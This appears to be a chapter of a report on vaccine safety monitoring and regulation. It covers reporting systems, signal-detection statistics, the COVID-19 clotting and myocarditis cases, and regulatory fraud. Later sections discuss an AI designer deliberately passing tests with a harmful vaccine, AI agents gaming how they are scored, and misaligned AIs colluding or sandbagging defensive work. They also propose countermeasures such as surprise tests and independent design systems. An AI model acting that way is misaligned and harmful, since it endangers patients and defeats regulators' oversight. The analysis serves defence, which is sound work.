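In the Access Consortium, one agency reviews the human trials and the others comment after reading its report, so they are likely to start from its assumptions. Instead, two agencies could receive the trial participants' records on the same day, work separately for the 90 days already set aside, and exchange reports only when both had finished. This would take more staff but would not delay the vaccine.

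## Safety monitoring after release

Monitoring a product after release, when millions of people take it, can reveal harms that the trials missed. This monitoring, called pharmacovigilance, relies on reports from doctors and patients to identify possible harms, and on large collections of health records to test whether the product caused them.

### Reports and records

Anyone can file a report with VAERS, the US reporting system for vaccines, or with Britain's Yellow Card scheme. The European Medicines Agency's EudraVigilance gathers reports from across the European Union. A report shows only that someone suspected the vaccine caused harm. These systems cover whole countries and accept reports of any symptom, including unexpected ones, but they don't record how many people took the product and stayed well. According to The Scientist's *The FDA's New Adverse Event Dashboard*, only about 10%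 of adverse events are reported, and reports surge when a product is in the news.

Linked health records include people who stayed well as well as those who became ill. The Vaccine Safety Datalink dates from 1990 and now combines vaccination and medical records for roughly 12 million patients (Klein 2023, *Rapid Generation of Vaccine Safety Evidence During COVID-19*). The FDA's Sentinel system does something similar with insurance claims. In the Nordic countries, every resident has an identity number that appears in both vaccination and hospital registers, so researchers can follow almost the whole population.

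### How analysts decide that there are too many cases

The simplest method compares the number of cases observed with the number expected without the vaccine. By early April 2021, EudraVigilance held 169 reports of clots in the veins draining the brain, among about 34 million people who had received the AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine. *Thrombotic Thrombocytopenia after COVID-19 Vaccination* gives the normal rate as 2 to 16 cases per million people a year, and suggests that the reports might fall within that range. But this compares a few weeks of reports with a full year of expected cases. In 28 days, 34 million people would normally have between 5 (34 × 2 × 28/365) and 42 cases (34 × 16 × 28/365). Even over two months, the upper figure would be only about 90.

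If analysts don't know how many people took a vaccine, they can compare its reports with those for other vaccines. The proportional reporting ratio is the share of one vaccine's reports that mention a symptom, divided by the same share for the comparison vaccines. The table uses VAERS counts for Johnson & Johnson's Janssen vaccine from *Profiling COVID-19 Vaccine Adverse Events by Statistical and Ontological Analysis*.

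| Reports | Janssen | Pfizer and Moderna | Ratio | Ratio against all other vaccines in VAERS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63,801 | 651,738 | | |
| Blood clots | 992 (1.55%) | 2,904 (0.45%) | 3.5 | 6.8 |
| Guillain-Barré syndrome | 233 (0.37%) | 583 (0.09%) | 4.1 | 1.3 |

Analysts often investigate a ratio of 2 or more. Both conditions pass that level when the comparison is with the mRNA vaccines. When the comparison is with all other vaccines, Guillain-Barré syndrome looks almost normal, presumably because those include flu vaccines, after which doctors have been watching for the syndrome since 1976. A poor choice of comparison can therefore hide a real risk like this one, for which the FDA added a warning to the Janssen vaccine in July 2021.

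Health agencies also want to check the numbers every week, but repeated checks raise the chance of a false alarm, just as they do in a trial. Researchers at the Datalink developed a solution called rapid cycle analysis in the early 2000s, according to *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance* (Gandhi, Iannacone and colleagues, 2025), a review by Pfizer staff. *Post-approval safety studies of vaccines in pregnancy* explains that analysts set the total chance of a false alarm in advance, then use up part of it at each check.

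Suppose they expect μ cases and find a larger number, c. They calculate how much more probable that result would be if the vaccine had multiplied the risk by c/μ than if it had no effect:

(c/μ)^c × e^−(c − μ)

If two cases are expected and eight are found, the likelihood ratio is 4^8 × e^−6, or about 160. If five are found, it is about 5. The alarm level in a typical design is around 30, so eight cases would raise the alarm but five would not. In a single check, five or more cases would occur by chance about one time in 20, but such a cluster would be much less surprising over months of weekly checks.

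*Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea* applies this kind of test, month by month, to the records of more than 43 million vaccinated people. It finds a signal for heart inflammation after mRNA vaccines. As a control, the researchers also tested for a bowel condition that the vaccines should not affect. They did the analysis retrospectively, so it gave no early warning, but it shows that the method is feasible with national records.

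### Clots after the adenovirus vaccines

The AstraZeneca and Janssen vaccines, like Sputnik V, use adenoviruses as carriers. In March 2021, several European countries suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine after doctors reported clots in unusual places in recently vaccinated people. Many of these patients also had low levels of platelets, the blood cells that help clots form. The combination was strange because a shortage of platelets normally causes bleeding.

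About 20 million people in the European Union and Britain had received the vaccine by mid-March. On 7 April, when the total was about 34 million, the European Medicines Agency listed the condition as a very rare side effect. Britain advised healthy people under 30 to take a different vaccine, and later extended this advice to people under 40. By September, the rate in Yellow Card reports was 14.9 cases per million first doses and 1.9 per million second doses, and 17% of the patients had died, according to *Thrombotic and Thromboembolic Complications After Vaccination Against COVID-19*.

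American officials already knew what to look for when similar reports arrived about the Janssen vaccine, which FDA had authorized on 27 February. *Safety Monitoring of the Janssen (Johnson & Johnson) COVID-19 Vaccine* (Shay, Gee and colleagues, 2021) describes how CDC and FDA recommended a pause on 13 April after six reports of brain clots with low platelets among about 6.8 million doses given. The agencies lifted the pause ten days later and added a warning, but in May 2022 FDA restricted the vaccine to adults who could not or would not take another COVID-19 vaccine.

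Six cases in 6.8 million doses is less than one per million. *Activation of coagulation and proinflammatory pathways in thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome* reports a later count of 60 cases and nine deaths among more than 17 million people, or 3.5 cases per million. The first figure was low partly because it covered only clots in the brain, but early counts also leave out cases not yet diagnosed or reported.

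The Datalink could not have found this harm at the time. It covers about 4% of Americans, so its members would have received roughly 245,000 of those 6.8 million doses. At the later rate, they would have had less than one case on average. Combining records from several countries helps only a little with such a rare harm. *Comparative risk of thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome or thromboembolic events*, which uses data from five European countries and the United States, reports a 30% higher risk of low platelets after a first AstraZeneca dose than after a first Pfizer dose. However, its result for clots after the Janssen vaccine needs confirmation.

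### Heart inflammation after the mRNA vaccines

Myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, did not appear as a side effect in the published results of the main COVID-19 vaccine trials. US officials still monitored for it from the start because COVID-19 itself can cause it. The National Academies' *Vaccine Risk Monitoring and Evaluation at the Centers for Disease Control* (2025) describes what happened next.

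Israel's health ministry began asking hospitals for cases of myocarditis after Covid-19 vaccination in February 2021, after doctors had reported some. CDC staff reported no warning sign in January or on 1 March. By the end of April, US military doctors had found 23 cases in men after 2.8 million doses, 20 of them after the second dose. On 17 May, the group reviewing the data for CDC's vaccine advisers still considered the overall number of reports normal, though the cases were concentrated in young men within four days of a second dose. A week later, VAERS had more reports than expected for people aged 16 to 24.

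By 11 June, after about 300 million doses, VAERS had 1,226 reports of inflammation of the heart or its lining. In the Datalink's whole population, the rate in the three weeks after a dose was slightly above normal, and the test did not flag it. Among people aged 12 to 39, it was 3.5 times the normal rate. An average over the whole population can hide a problem in one group. For example, if a vaccine quadruples the risk in a group that normally has a tenth of the cases, the total number of cases rises by only 30%.

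FDA added a warning about myocarditis on 25 June 2021, 193 days after the first American outside a trial received a vaccine. By then, CDC had confirmed 323 of the reported cases. *SARS-CoV-2 Related Myocarditis* gives a rate of about 40 cases per million second doses in males under 30 and four per million in females of that age. In later US data, the rate was highest in males aged 15 to 17, at about 106 per million. CDC's advisers concluded that the benefits still clearly outweighed the risks at every age. Finland stopped giving Moderna's vaccine to men under 30 that October because the risk seemed higher than with Pfizer's.

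Doctors could connect both harms to the vaccines because patients went to hospital within days or weeks of a dose, and standard tests confirmed the diagnosis. Brain clots with low platelets are so unusual that six cases stood out. Myocarditis is more common, but few doctors expect to see it in several otherwise healthy teenagers in one month. The bowel blockages from RotaShield were also easy to notice, unlike the narcolepsy after Pandemrix.

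### Doses given before a warning

If clinics give 3 million doses a day and officials need 30 days to recognise a harm, clinics will have given 90 million doses before the warning. A staged release reduces this number by giving fewer doses a day at first. The table assumes one dose per person, a harm that affects one person in 100,000, and 3 million doses a day after the first 30 days.

| Doses a day in the first 30 days | Doses before the warning | People harmed | Delay for people vaccinated later |
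|---|---|---|---|
| 3 million | 90 million | 900 | None |
| 1 million | 30 million | 300 | 20 days |
| 300,000 | 9 million | 90 | 27 days |
| 30,000 | 900,000 | 9 | 30 days |

The slowest schedule may not produce a warning in time. Nine cases could be enough to raise a warning if the condition is as unusual as brain clots with low platelets, but nine extra strokes among 900,000 people would probably go unnoticed.

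The delay also causes deaths. Suppose the disease kills one unvaccinated person in 10,000 each month and the vaccine prevents 90% of those deaths. If 100 million people wait an extra 27 days, about 8,100 more of them will die, but 810 fewer will suffer the side effect. If the side effect were ten times as common and always fatal, the delay would prevent as many deaths as it caused. Giving the early doses to the people most at risk from the disease would prevent many of the deaths from the delay.

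Vaccination campaigns often start slowly because factories can't make enough doses at first. Americans received only about 10 million doses in the first 30 days of the COVID-19 campaign. But health workers and nursing home residents were vaccinated first, and most young men months later, so the slow start revealed little about the vaccines' risks to young men. A better plan would offer some early doses to every age group. If 200,000 males under 30 had received both doses early, about eight would have developed myocarditis, compared with the half a case or so normally expected among them in a week. With close follow-up, doctors could have noticed the excess long before the general campaign reached that age group.

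### Harms that these systems are likely to miss

A country of 300 million that vaccinates 3 million people a day could finish in 100 days. If the vaccine caused a harm that took a year to appear, the warning would come after everyone had been vaccinated. Few doctors would think to ask about a dose given a year earlier, so they could miss the connection. The warning would also come too late if a later infection triggers the harm and the virus is rare for a while.

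Once most people have been vaccinated, researchers also have few unvaccinated people to compare them with. Those who still refuse tend to differ from everyone else in age, health and how often they see a doctor. Comparisons with earlier years can also mislead if the pandemic has kept people away from hospitals, or if the infection causes the same illness as the vaccine. For COVID-19 vaccines, the Datalink's researchers avoided these problems by comparing people in the first three weeks after a dose with people in the fourth to sixth weeks. This works well for sudden illnesses, but a harm that began in the fifth week would raise the rate in the comparison group and make the vaccine look safer than it was.

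It is hard to tell whether a vaccine caused a common symptom, even with data from millions of people. V-safe, a CDC programme that asked 9.3 million volunteers about their health by smartphone, received reports of changes to menstrual cycles in late 2021. Such changes are so common that researchers could not tell from the reports whether the vaccines were responsible, and had to set up a separate study using the Datalink. The National Academies found that public concern often grew faster than researchers could analyse the data.

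Suppose 10 million vaccinated people would normally have 100,000 heart attacks in a year, and the vaccine causes 10,000 more. Chance would change the total by only a few hundred, so the increase would be obvious if researchers knew the normal rate exactly. But if their estimate of that rate is 10% too high, they would expect 110,000 heart attacks and see no increase. Studying another 10 million people would not help if the estimate had the same error.

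A lottery would solve much of this problem. While doses are scarce, officials could randomly choose who is invited first within each age and risk group. Researchers could then compare the people invited first with a similar group still waiting, without holding back any doses. This would reveal common harms that begin within weeks, but not those that take years.

### The American systems in 2025 and 2026

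The National Academies judged CDC's monitoring of COVID-19 vaccines timely and scientifically sound, but noted that incompatible state data systems had hindered it. The office responsible had $51.5 million and 43 full-time staff in the 2025 financial year, according to their review. Its budget was more than twice its pre-pandemic level, but its contract staff had fallen from 122 during the emergency to 21.

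Publishing the data has since become a bigger problem than funding. The Scientist's *Nearly Half of Once Frequently Updated CDC Databases Are Now Outdated* describes an audit of 82 public databases that CDC used to update at least monthly. By October 2025, the agency had stopped updating 38 of them without explanation, and 33 of those covered vaccination. This left outsiders with less data to check official claims, though it doesn't mean that VAERS or the Datalink had stopped working.

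Reason's *Trump's Health Bureaucrats Are Undermining Confidence in Vaccines* (May 2026) described a *New York Times* report that the FDA had blocked publication of several safety studies it had supported. One examined 14 possible side effects of COVID-19 vaccines in 7.5 million older people and found no new warning signs. Vinay Prasad, then the FDA's vaccine chief, had claimed in an internal email that the vaccines had killed at least ten children, but according to Reason, nobody has released evidence for this. If officials make alarming claims and hold back reassuring studies, doctors will find it harder to recognise a warning that deserves action.

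In March 2026, FDA launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System, which combines databases that received about 6 million reports a year. FDA says the system publishes reports in real time instead of quarterly. Faster publication could save days in an emergency. But The Scientist points out that the site still doesn't show how many people took each drug, and that it contains duplicate reports.

On 8 October 2026, the US health department announced a clinic for people who become ill after vaccination, a proposal to pay doctors for filing VAERS reports, and a requirement that electronic health records capture suspected reactions, according to CIDRAP's *A vaccine injury initiative, a contested hepatitis B trial*. *RFK Jr. Seeks To Peek at Americans' Medical Records for Clues* (Seitz and Tahir, 2026) reports that the department also wants medical records from the state organisations that help hospitals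 share them.

Paying doctors for reports should reduce missed cases, since they now file them in their own time. It would also sharply increase the number of reports for reasons unrelated to safety, making comparisons with earlier years difficult. Wider access to records is potentially more valuable, because it would show how many vaccinated people stayed well. Critics doubt that the department, under a health secretary who has long attacked vaccines, will use the data fairly. Daniel Salmon, a vaccine-safety researcher at Johns Hopkins University, welcomed more research but said it "needs to be rigorous science", according to History of Vaccines' *Vaccine Injuries Are Real, Rare, and Dwarfed by the Diseases They Prevent* (2026). Publishing each study's plan in advance, and its result whatever the outcome, would do much to meet that condition.

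### AI that reads safety reports

Since June 2025, FDA staff have had a general AI assistant, Elsa, whose intended uses include summarising reports of side effects, according to Axios' *FDA launches agencywide AI tool* (2025). HHS's *LLM-Assisted VAERS Analyses* describes a language model the agency is developing to help reviewers search VAERS. Another tool would look for patterns in VAERS and propose hypotheses about harm. It was still in development in February 2026, according to Mother Jones' *Health Department Will Mine Unverified Vaccine Injury Claims With New AI Tool* (2026).

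Much of the useful detail in a report is in the free text, where a doctor might mention a low platelet count without entering it as a separate symptom. Software that reads every report within minutes could detect combinations of symptoms sooner than a small team could, but it can also produce many false leads. If it checks 10,000 pairs of vaccines and symptoms, with a 5% risk of a false positive for each, it will flag about 500 pairs by chance. Researchers would need to test the leads in linked records before anyone announced them.

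Missed reports are more dangerous than false alarms because nobody investigates them. The FDA could have doctors regularly read a random sample of the reports that the software marked as unimportant. If one in 100 of those reports had been wrongly dismissed, a sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one mistake.

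## When the designer may be trying to pass the tests

Honest errors don't depend on which tests the regulators chose, but an adversarial designer, one that wants a harmful product to pass, would choose the product with those tests in mind.

A school exam might cover ten of the hundred topics in a course. A high mark is normally good evidence that the student knows the other ninety, but if the student saw the questions beforehand, it is evidence only about those ten.

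### How much a pass is worth

Suppose 100 of every 1,000 candidate vaccines are harmful, and safe vaccines always pass a certain test. If harmful vaccines fail it 90% of the time, 10 of them pass, along with the 900 safe ones. A vaccine that passes then has about a 1.1% chance of being harmful (10 ÷ 910), down from 10%. If harmful vaccines fail 5% of the time, 95 of them pass, and the chance falls only to 9.5% (95 ÷ 995).

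Bayes' rule gives the general result. Let p be the share of vaccines that are harmful before the test, d the chance that a harmful vaccine fails, and s the chance that a safe one passes. After a pass, the chance that the vaccine is harmful is:

p(1 − d) ÷ [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)s]

The table extends the example to several tests, assuming that their results are independent.

| Tests passed | Chance of harm if harmful vaccines fail each test 90% of the time | Chance of harm if they fail each test 5% of the time |
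|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 1.1% | 9.5% |
| 2 | 0.11% | 9.1% |
| 3 | 0.01% | 8.7% |

A vaccine would have to pass 45 of the weak tests to give regulators as much reason to trust it as passing one strong test would.

In practice, safe vaccines fail too, often because they don't work. If 80% of the safe vaccines passed, 720 would get through along with the 95 harmful ones, and a vaccine that passed would have an 11.7% chance of being harmful. Passing would slightly increase the suspicion that a vaccine was harmful, because harmful vaccines would pass more often than safe ones.

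Even if honest mistakes are far more common than deliberate harm by an AI at the start, testing can reverse the balance, so regulators need to look for both. Suppose that 10,000 of every million designs contain an honest error and 1,000 are harmful on purpose. Three successive tests, each catching 90% of the errors and 5% of the deliberate harms that reach it, would leave 10 errors and 857 deliberate harms. The total risk would have fallen by more than 90%, but nearly all of the remaining risk would come from deliberate harm.

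Nobody knows the real detection rate for an adversarial designer, and it would vary by test. It would be very high for a large placebo-controlled trial of a vaccine that made many people ill within weeks, and much lower for a computer's safety prediction.

### Selection without malice

Flaws can collect where the tests are weak even if nobody wants to cause harm. Design software proposes thousands of molecules, and developers keep the ones with the best predicted safety. Some of these score well because they are safe, and others because the prediction is wrong. The more strictly developers select on the score, the more they also select for prediction errors.

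Rewarding an AI for good test results could make this worse. Evaluators reported in 2026 that some AI agents exploit the way they are scored instead of doing the task as intended. A system trained to design vaccines that pass tests might do the same without intending to harm patients. In the near future, this seems more likely than a deliberate attempt to harm them, and it is easier to deal with because researchers can test the chosen molecule in a new experiment that wasn't used to select it.

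### How regulators deal with dishonest people

Regulators have long dealt with companies and doctors who cheat. FDA inspectors visit factories and compare the company's reports with the original laboratory records. They also visit some of the clinics that ran a trial and check the submitted results against patients' charts and consent forms.

Inspectors can visit only a few trial sites. The US health department's inspector general estimated in 2007 that the FDA had inspected about 1% of sites over the previous several years. If one of a hundred clinics invents its data and inspectors visit five at random, they have a 5% chance of visiting that clinic.

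The FDA improves these odds by choosing clinics that enrolled many patients or reported unusual results. This worked in 2002, during a safety trial of the antibiotic Ketek. Inspectors visited the doctor who had enrolled the most patients, more than 400, and discovered that she had invented some of them. But the FDA did not tell its outside advisers about the fraud before they voted on the drug in January 2003.

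The best-known recent case is Ranbaxy, an Indian generic drug maker. In May 2013 its American subsidiary pleaded guilty to three felony counts over drugs from two Indian factories that did not meet safety standards and four counts of making false statements, according to Business Standard. Skadden's *Ranbaxy Resolves Criminal and Civil Charges Through Record Settlement* (2013) adds that the company admitted failing to file reports the FDA required. Ranbaxy paid $150 million in criminal penalties and $350 million to settle civil claims, according to HHS OIG's *Generic Drug Manufacturer Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty and Agrees to pay $500 Million* (2013).

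The exact length of the fraud is uncertain. The civil settlement covered claims to US government health programmes from April 2003 to September 2010, but these were allegations that the company paid to settle. Officials responded slowly. Dinesh Thakur, a former Ranbaxy executive, first contacted FDA in 2005, but the agency did not ban about 30 of the company's drugs until 2008. A court order followed in 2012 and the guilty plea a year later.

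Thakur's lawyer called him "the original source" of the information that led to the government's actions, according to Associated Press' *Drug manufacturer agrees to $500 million penalty* (2013). Thakur received about $49 million of the settlement. Rewards like this give employees a reason to report fraud that inspectors would struggle to find.

They would be less useful against an AI. Employees might notice that a design system was behaving oddly, but an AI that worked alone would have no colleague who knew its plans. Fines and prison deter people, but there is no reason to expect them to deter a misaligned AI. These penalties could still give a company's managers a strong reason to supervise the AI.

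Data audits could also miss a harmful design if its records were entirely accurate. Ranbaxy gave regulators false information, so inspectors could in principle expose the fraud by comparing its statements with its records. But with a harmful design, the substance in the vial could match the design file and the mice could have responded as reported. Auditors would then correctly find that nobody had falsified anything.

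### What regulators ask about AI

FDA's January 2025 draft guidance covers AI that produces evidence for regulators, but not AI in drug discovery. FDA still listed it as a draft in July 2026, and there was no sign of a final version by late November.

The guidance has seven steps. Suppose a company wants to use a model to decide which trial volunteers can safely go home soon after a dose. The company would:

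1. State the question that the model will help to answer.
2. Define what the model will do, and what other evidence people will use.
3. Assess the risk, which depends on how much the decision relies on the model and how serious a mistake would be.
4. Write a plan for testing the model, including a description of its training data.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Record the results and any departures from the plan.
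7. Decide whether the model is good enough for that use.

If an AI proposes an antigen that a company then tests in animals, the guidance does not cover the AI's choice, but it does cover any AI prediction of the antigen's safety that the company submits. This division is reasonable for unintentional errors, but the seven steps include no separate check for a model that performs well because it is trying to pass. A company would mostly show that the model was accurate on test data, which is good evidence only if the model behaves the same way in real use.

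Tala Fakhouri helped write the guidance at FDA and now advises drug companies. Trang (2026), in *A former AI regulator, now in industry*, reports her complaint that companies read FDA's rules too cautiously. One large company tried to apply software rules from 2002 to a language model, although those rules assume that a program gives the same output every time. Fakhouri also said that FDA's inspectors helped develop the 2025 guidance and were trained on it. This is encouraging because inspectors are the staff most likely to find false records.

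The FDA and the European Medicines Agency issued ten joint principles on AI in drug development on 14 January 2026 (Al-Faruque, 2026, *EMA, FDA issue joint AI guiding principles for drug developers*). The document lists only laboratory and animal studies, human trials, manufacturing and monitoring after approval. It does not list discovery, although some commentators describe the principles as covering early research.

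EMA's *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (2026) includes several principles that would help people check an AI's work. It asks developers to document where their data came from, how they processed it and what analytical decisions they made, so that others can verify each step. It also asks them to assess the whole system, including how people work with the AI. The first principle is that AI should align with "ethical and human-centric values", but the document does not explain how a regulator would check this.

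FDA has already enforced the older rule that people remain responsible for the work. In April 2026 it sent a warning letter to a manufacturer that had used AI to write product specifications, manufacturing procedures and control records. According to Mondaq's *FDA Moves On Two Fronts* (2026), when inspectors found gaps in the testing of the manufacturing process, company representatives said they had not known about the requirements because the AI had not mentioned them. The inspectors found that the people who should have checked the AI's work had not done so, a finding that did not depend on whether the AI was trustworthy.

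### AI in the regulator's own work

FDA is also using more AI itself. *Report From FDLI Annual Meeting* (Turow, 2026) describes how the agency is connecting Elsa, its AI assistant, to a platform that combines more than 40 data sources. Officials said staff had spent about half their time gathering information for reviews. If AI does more of that work, reviewers could have more time to think about the evidence.

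Steven Musser, an FDA official, described two weaknesses of AI tools at the same conference. A tool might report that 100 papers found a substance dangerous and three found it safe, without considering which studies were better. Its answers can also change when someone repeats the question. FDA has an automated system that checks AI outputs against the agency's own data, which should help with ordinary mistakes.

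Turow advises companies to run their applications through AI before they submit them. This is an easy way for an honest company to find errors. But reviewers then learn less when their own AI finds no problem, because the company may already have removed everything that a similar program would flag. The review is most valuable where people ask questions that the company's software did not cover.

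FDA faces a trade-off over how much to disclose about its reviewers' use of AI. Fakhouri told PharmaVoice that she doesn't believe staff use Elsa to make final decisions, but that companies should know more about how reviewers use AI so that they can prepare suitable data. Telling them more would be fair to honest applicants. The agency could publish the general uses and keep some specific checks private, much as tax authorities explain the rules without announcing whom they will audit.

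The same applies to inspections. In May 2026 FDA announced a pilot that uses AI to identify low-risk facilities for one-day visits. This saves inspectors' time if the risk scores are accurate, but a dishonest company would have a strong reason to look low-risk. FDA could protect against this by fully inspecting a few randomly chosen facilities that were rated low-risk.

### Whether strong biodefences would be enough

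Some people argue that strong enough defences against disease could allow society to survive a hostile AI. Much of the debate concerns *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In one of its endings, governments and companies trust a misaligned AI, which then kills most people with biological weapons in 2030.

In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects that the scenario gives the AI enormous new powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly the same. He thinks better ventilation, air filters and ultraviolet light could reduce the spread of airborne disease fourfold. Rapid testing could reduce it another threefold, and stronger immune defences by a further factor of 1.5, for an 18-fold reduction in total.

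Buterin concludes that a reduction of 10 to 20 times would stop even measles from spreading, but this is true only near the top of his range. In a population without immunity, one person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others, so an 18-fold reduction would bring this to one or fewer, while a tenfold reduction would leave it between 1.2 and 1.8. The calculation also assumes that each measure works as well in combination with the others as it does alone. His broader point does not depend on stopping every infection, because even a fair chance that an attack would fail might deter an AI that already had a lot to lose.

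Critics reply that the hostile AI might build the defences itself. In the comments on *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025), Abram Demski points out that the best AI systems in the scenario are allied with one another. If a defence threatened their plans, they could fail to produce it or produce a poor version. Demski also doubts that more AI companies would solve this, since they would all train their systems with similar methods and data.

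Tom Davidson, another commenter, suggests asking the AI for its 50 most promising defensive projects and asking human experts for a separate list. If the experts had a great idea that the AI had missed, this would be some evidence that the AI was holding back. Kokotajlo doubts that this would work, because experts rarely agree on which ideas are best, so a missing one could look like an ordinary difference of opinion. Lukas Finnveden thinks the check could have a substantial effect if everyone at the AI company supported it. Kokotajlo accepts that this would be a different situation, but he had imagined that the leaders would trust the AI and only a few employees would be worried.

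Buterin partly answers the critics by saying that his defences would work only if the hostile AI did not control local security, could not immediately hack everyone's systems and did not control the information people receive. The critics mostly doubt that these conditions would hold once one group of AI systems was far ahead. Neither side can settle this with present evidence, because it depends on how power would be distributed among systems that do not exist yet.

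But some defences are much easier to check than others. An engineer can use a simple instrument that predates modern AI to measure whether a filter removes particles from the air. In Buterin's calculation, cleaner air and rapid testing provide a 12-fold reduction without putting anything new into anyone's body. Immune treatments add only a factor of 1.5, and they would need long human trials if a distrusted AI designed them. Governments worried about hostile AI should therefore work on cleaner air first.

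*AI 2027*'s critics and defenders also discuss AI systems far more capable than people. *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* (2026) asks how anyone could judge whether such a system's answer was correct. People can test a vaccine on volunteers without following the AI's reasoning, but they would still have to rely on the AI for anything that the volunteers' health did not reveal during the trial.

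### Whether a designer could plan around a trial

Sceptics doubt that any designer could predict human biology well enough to make a harmful product pass. The product would have to work and appear safe in thousands of people of different ages and medical histories to reach the public, and then cause harm as planned. Designers who only want a product to work and be safe usually fail. The makers of pEVAC-PS, for example, predicted broad immunity and got a weak response, and TeGenero did not foresee a reaction that affected all six men who received TGN1412.

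This is a strong argument about current systems. A hostile AI would have as little data as honest developers have on how people respond to artificial proteins. If it guessed wrong, the product would most likely be useless or cause obvious illness in an early trial, and doctors would stop giving it.

The argument will weaken if prediction improves. Many supporters of AI-designed countermeasures hope that software will one day predict human responses accurately enough for developers to shorten trials. But software that accurate might also be able to predict which harms a trial would miss. It would therefore be inconsistent to shorten trials on the strength of AI's predictions and still dismiss deliberate harm on the grounds that AI understands human biology poorly.

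A hostile designer might also get more than one attempt. Most candidates from honest designers fail, so a few more failures would not attract much attention. But each failure would give toxicologists a chance to notice something strange in the product. If companies had to send the regulator the results and a sample of each failed candidate, investigators could look for patterns among designs from the same system.

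### Tests that the designer cannot foresee

Regulators usually agree on the main tests with a company in advance, which helps honest companies prepare. Regulators could keep those tests and add others after the company has finalized the design.

Suppose a laboratory draws five extra tests at random from a list of 20. If a harmful vaccine would pass ten of the 20, it has a 1.6% chance of passing all five. If it would pass 18, the chance is 55%. The draw has to happen after the design is final and outside the AI's control, because if the AI had the five tests in advance, its vaccine would need to pass only those.

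A comparable check exposed fraud at Volkswagen. The company sold millions of diesel cars that met pollution limits in official laboratory tests but not on the road. Researchers at West Virginia University, who were not looking for fraud, measured the exhaust while driving and reported the difference in 2014.

Extra tests also produce false alarms. If five independent tests each wrongly flag 5% of safe vaccines, about 23% of safe vaccines will fail at least one. In a pandemic, regulators should treat a failure as a reason to investigate quickly, not as an automatic rejection. Most of the testing could run alongside the early human trials, so it need not delay a vaccine that passes.

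Tests the designer doesn't expect won't help if no available test can detect the harm, as with narcolepsy after Pandemrix or an illness that begins two years after vaccination.

### Designs from unrelated systems

Governments could also buy vaccines from several design systems with different developers, training data and methods. Suppose each of three systems independently has a 1% chance of producing a harmful vaccine that passes every test. If everyone gets the same vaccine, there is a 1% chance that everyone gets a harmful one. If each vaccine goes to a third of the population, there is about a 3% chance that at least one is harmful, but only a one-in-a-million chance that all three are.

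The expected number of people who receive a harmful vaccine is the same whether officials use one vaccine or three. But using three makes a catastrophe that affects everyone far less likely. If officials assigned the vaccines at random, researchers could also compare the three groups for years without leaving anyone unprotected. They could detect a late harm from one vaccine even after the whole population had been vaccinated, which would be very difficult if everyone had received the same product. They would still miss a harm that all three vaccines shared.

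The main weakness is that the systems may be less independent than they look. In the experiment by Feldman and Feldman described earlier, three protein programs all missed the same three known interactions. Finnveden also warns that several misaligned AI systems might cooperate. It would be better to include at least one vaccine that people designed with older methods from a natural antigen. It might protect less well, but a fault in the newer design systems would be unlikely to affect it.

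### Raw data that people hold

An AI that analyses a trial could misreport the results even if the trial was sound. To prevent this, clinics could send the original records to the regulator and the safety board when they send them to the company. People would keep copies that no AI could change, and a separate team of statisticians would analyse them.

FDA has begun to test part of this arrangement in order to make decisions faster. In most early trials, clinics send their data to the company, which analyses it before submitting it to the agency. In two cancer trials by AstraZeneca and Amgen, FDA scientists can instead see important results as they emerge, according to Mondaq. Earlier access would also leave less opportunity for anyone to alter the results before FDA sees them. It would be even more useful if the data came directly from the clinics instead of through the company's software.

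The people holding the data would also need to have collected it without relying on the AI. A nurse can record a fever with a thermometer, and a hospital can confirm a death, but many laboratories now use software to read scans and tissue samples. Staff could store the original images and samples, then have specialists examine a random selection without seeing the software's results.

This protection does not extend to tests run only on a computer. FDA's September 2026 rule on drug testing counts computer modelling as a nonclinical test, along with experiments on cells and animals, according to National Law Review. A computer model's raw data are the program's own predictions, so keeping an accurate copy would not show whether they were true, which only a laboratory experiment could do.

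## Weighing delay against a harmful approval

More testing can lower the chance that a vaccine has a serious flaw, but never to zero, and people keep dying of the disease in the meantime. At some point, a regulator has to decide whether another month of tests is worth the deaths the delay will cause.

### Two ways to be wrong

A regulator can approve a product that turns out to be useless or harmful, or withhold one that would have saved lives. Statisticians call the first mistake a Type I error and the second a Type II error. For a trial of a given size, a stricter standard of proof makes Type I errors less likely and Type II errors more likely. A larger trial can reduce both, but it usually takes longer.

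Critics of the FDA, including the economist Milton Friedman, have long argued that officials fear approving a harmful drug more than delaying a good one, because the victims of a harmful approval are easier to identify. The family of someone who died waiting for a drug may never know that it would have helped. This is plausible in ordinary times. Frances Kelsey became famous for holding back thalidomide, and it is hard to think of an official equally famous for approving a good drug quickly. But in a pandemic, the deaths from delay are on the news every night. The FDA authorized hydroxychloroquine and convalescent plasma under political pressure to act, which suggests that fear of blame can push regulators toward approval as well as delay.

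### Setting the standard by the severity of the disease

Andrew Lo, a finance professor at MIT, and his colleagues have tried to calculate how strict the standard for approving a drug should be. By convention, a useless drug should have at most a 2.5% chance of passing its trial, whether it is meant for mild anaemia or pancreatic cancer. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) instead look for the false-approval rate that does patients the least harm overall.

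They give each error a cost per patient, on a scale from 0 (no loss of health) to 1 (death). Rejecting a good drug costs as much as the disease is severe, which they estimate from US data for 2010:

severity = (deaths + years lived with disability) ÷ (deaths + people living with the disease)

Each year lived with disability is weighted by the severity of the disability. To estimate the harm of approving a bad drug, they apply the same formula to the harmful effects of medical treatment in general. They use the result, 0.07, for every disease. They assume a drug has a 50% chance of working, then find the trial size and approval threshold with the lowest expected harm. That harm includes harm to volunteers who receive a bad drug and to everyone who waits for a good one.

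| Disease | Severity | Best false-approval rate | Patients in each trial group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Influenza | 0.20 | 6.0% | 1,744 |
| HIV/AIDS | 0.10 | 2.8% | 2,087 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

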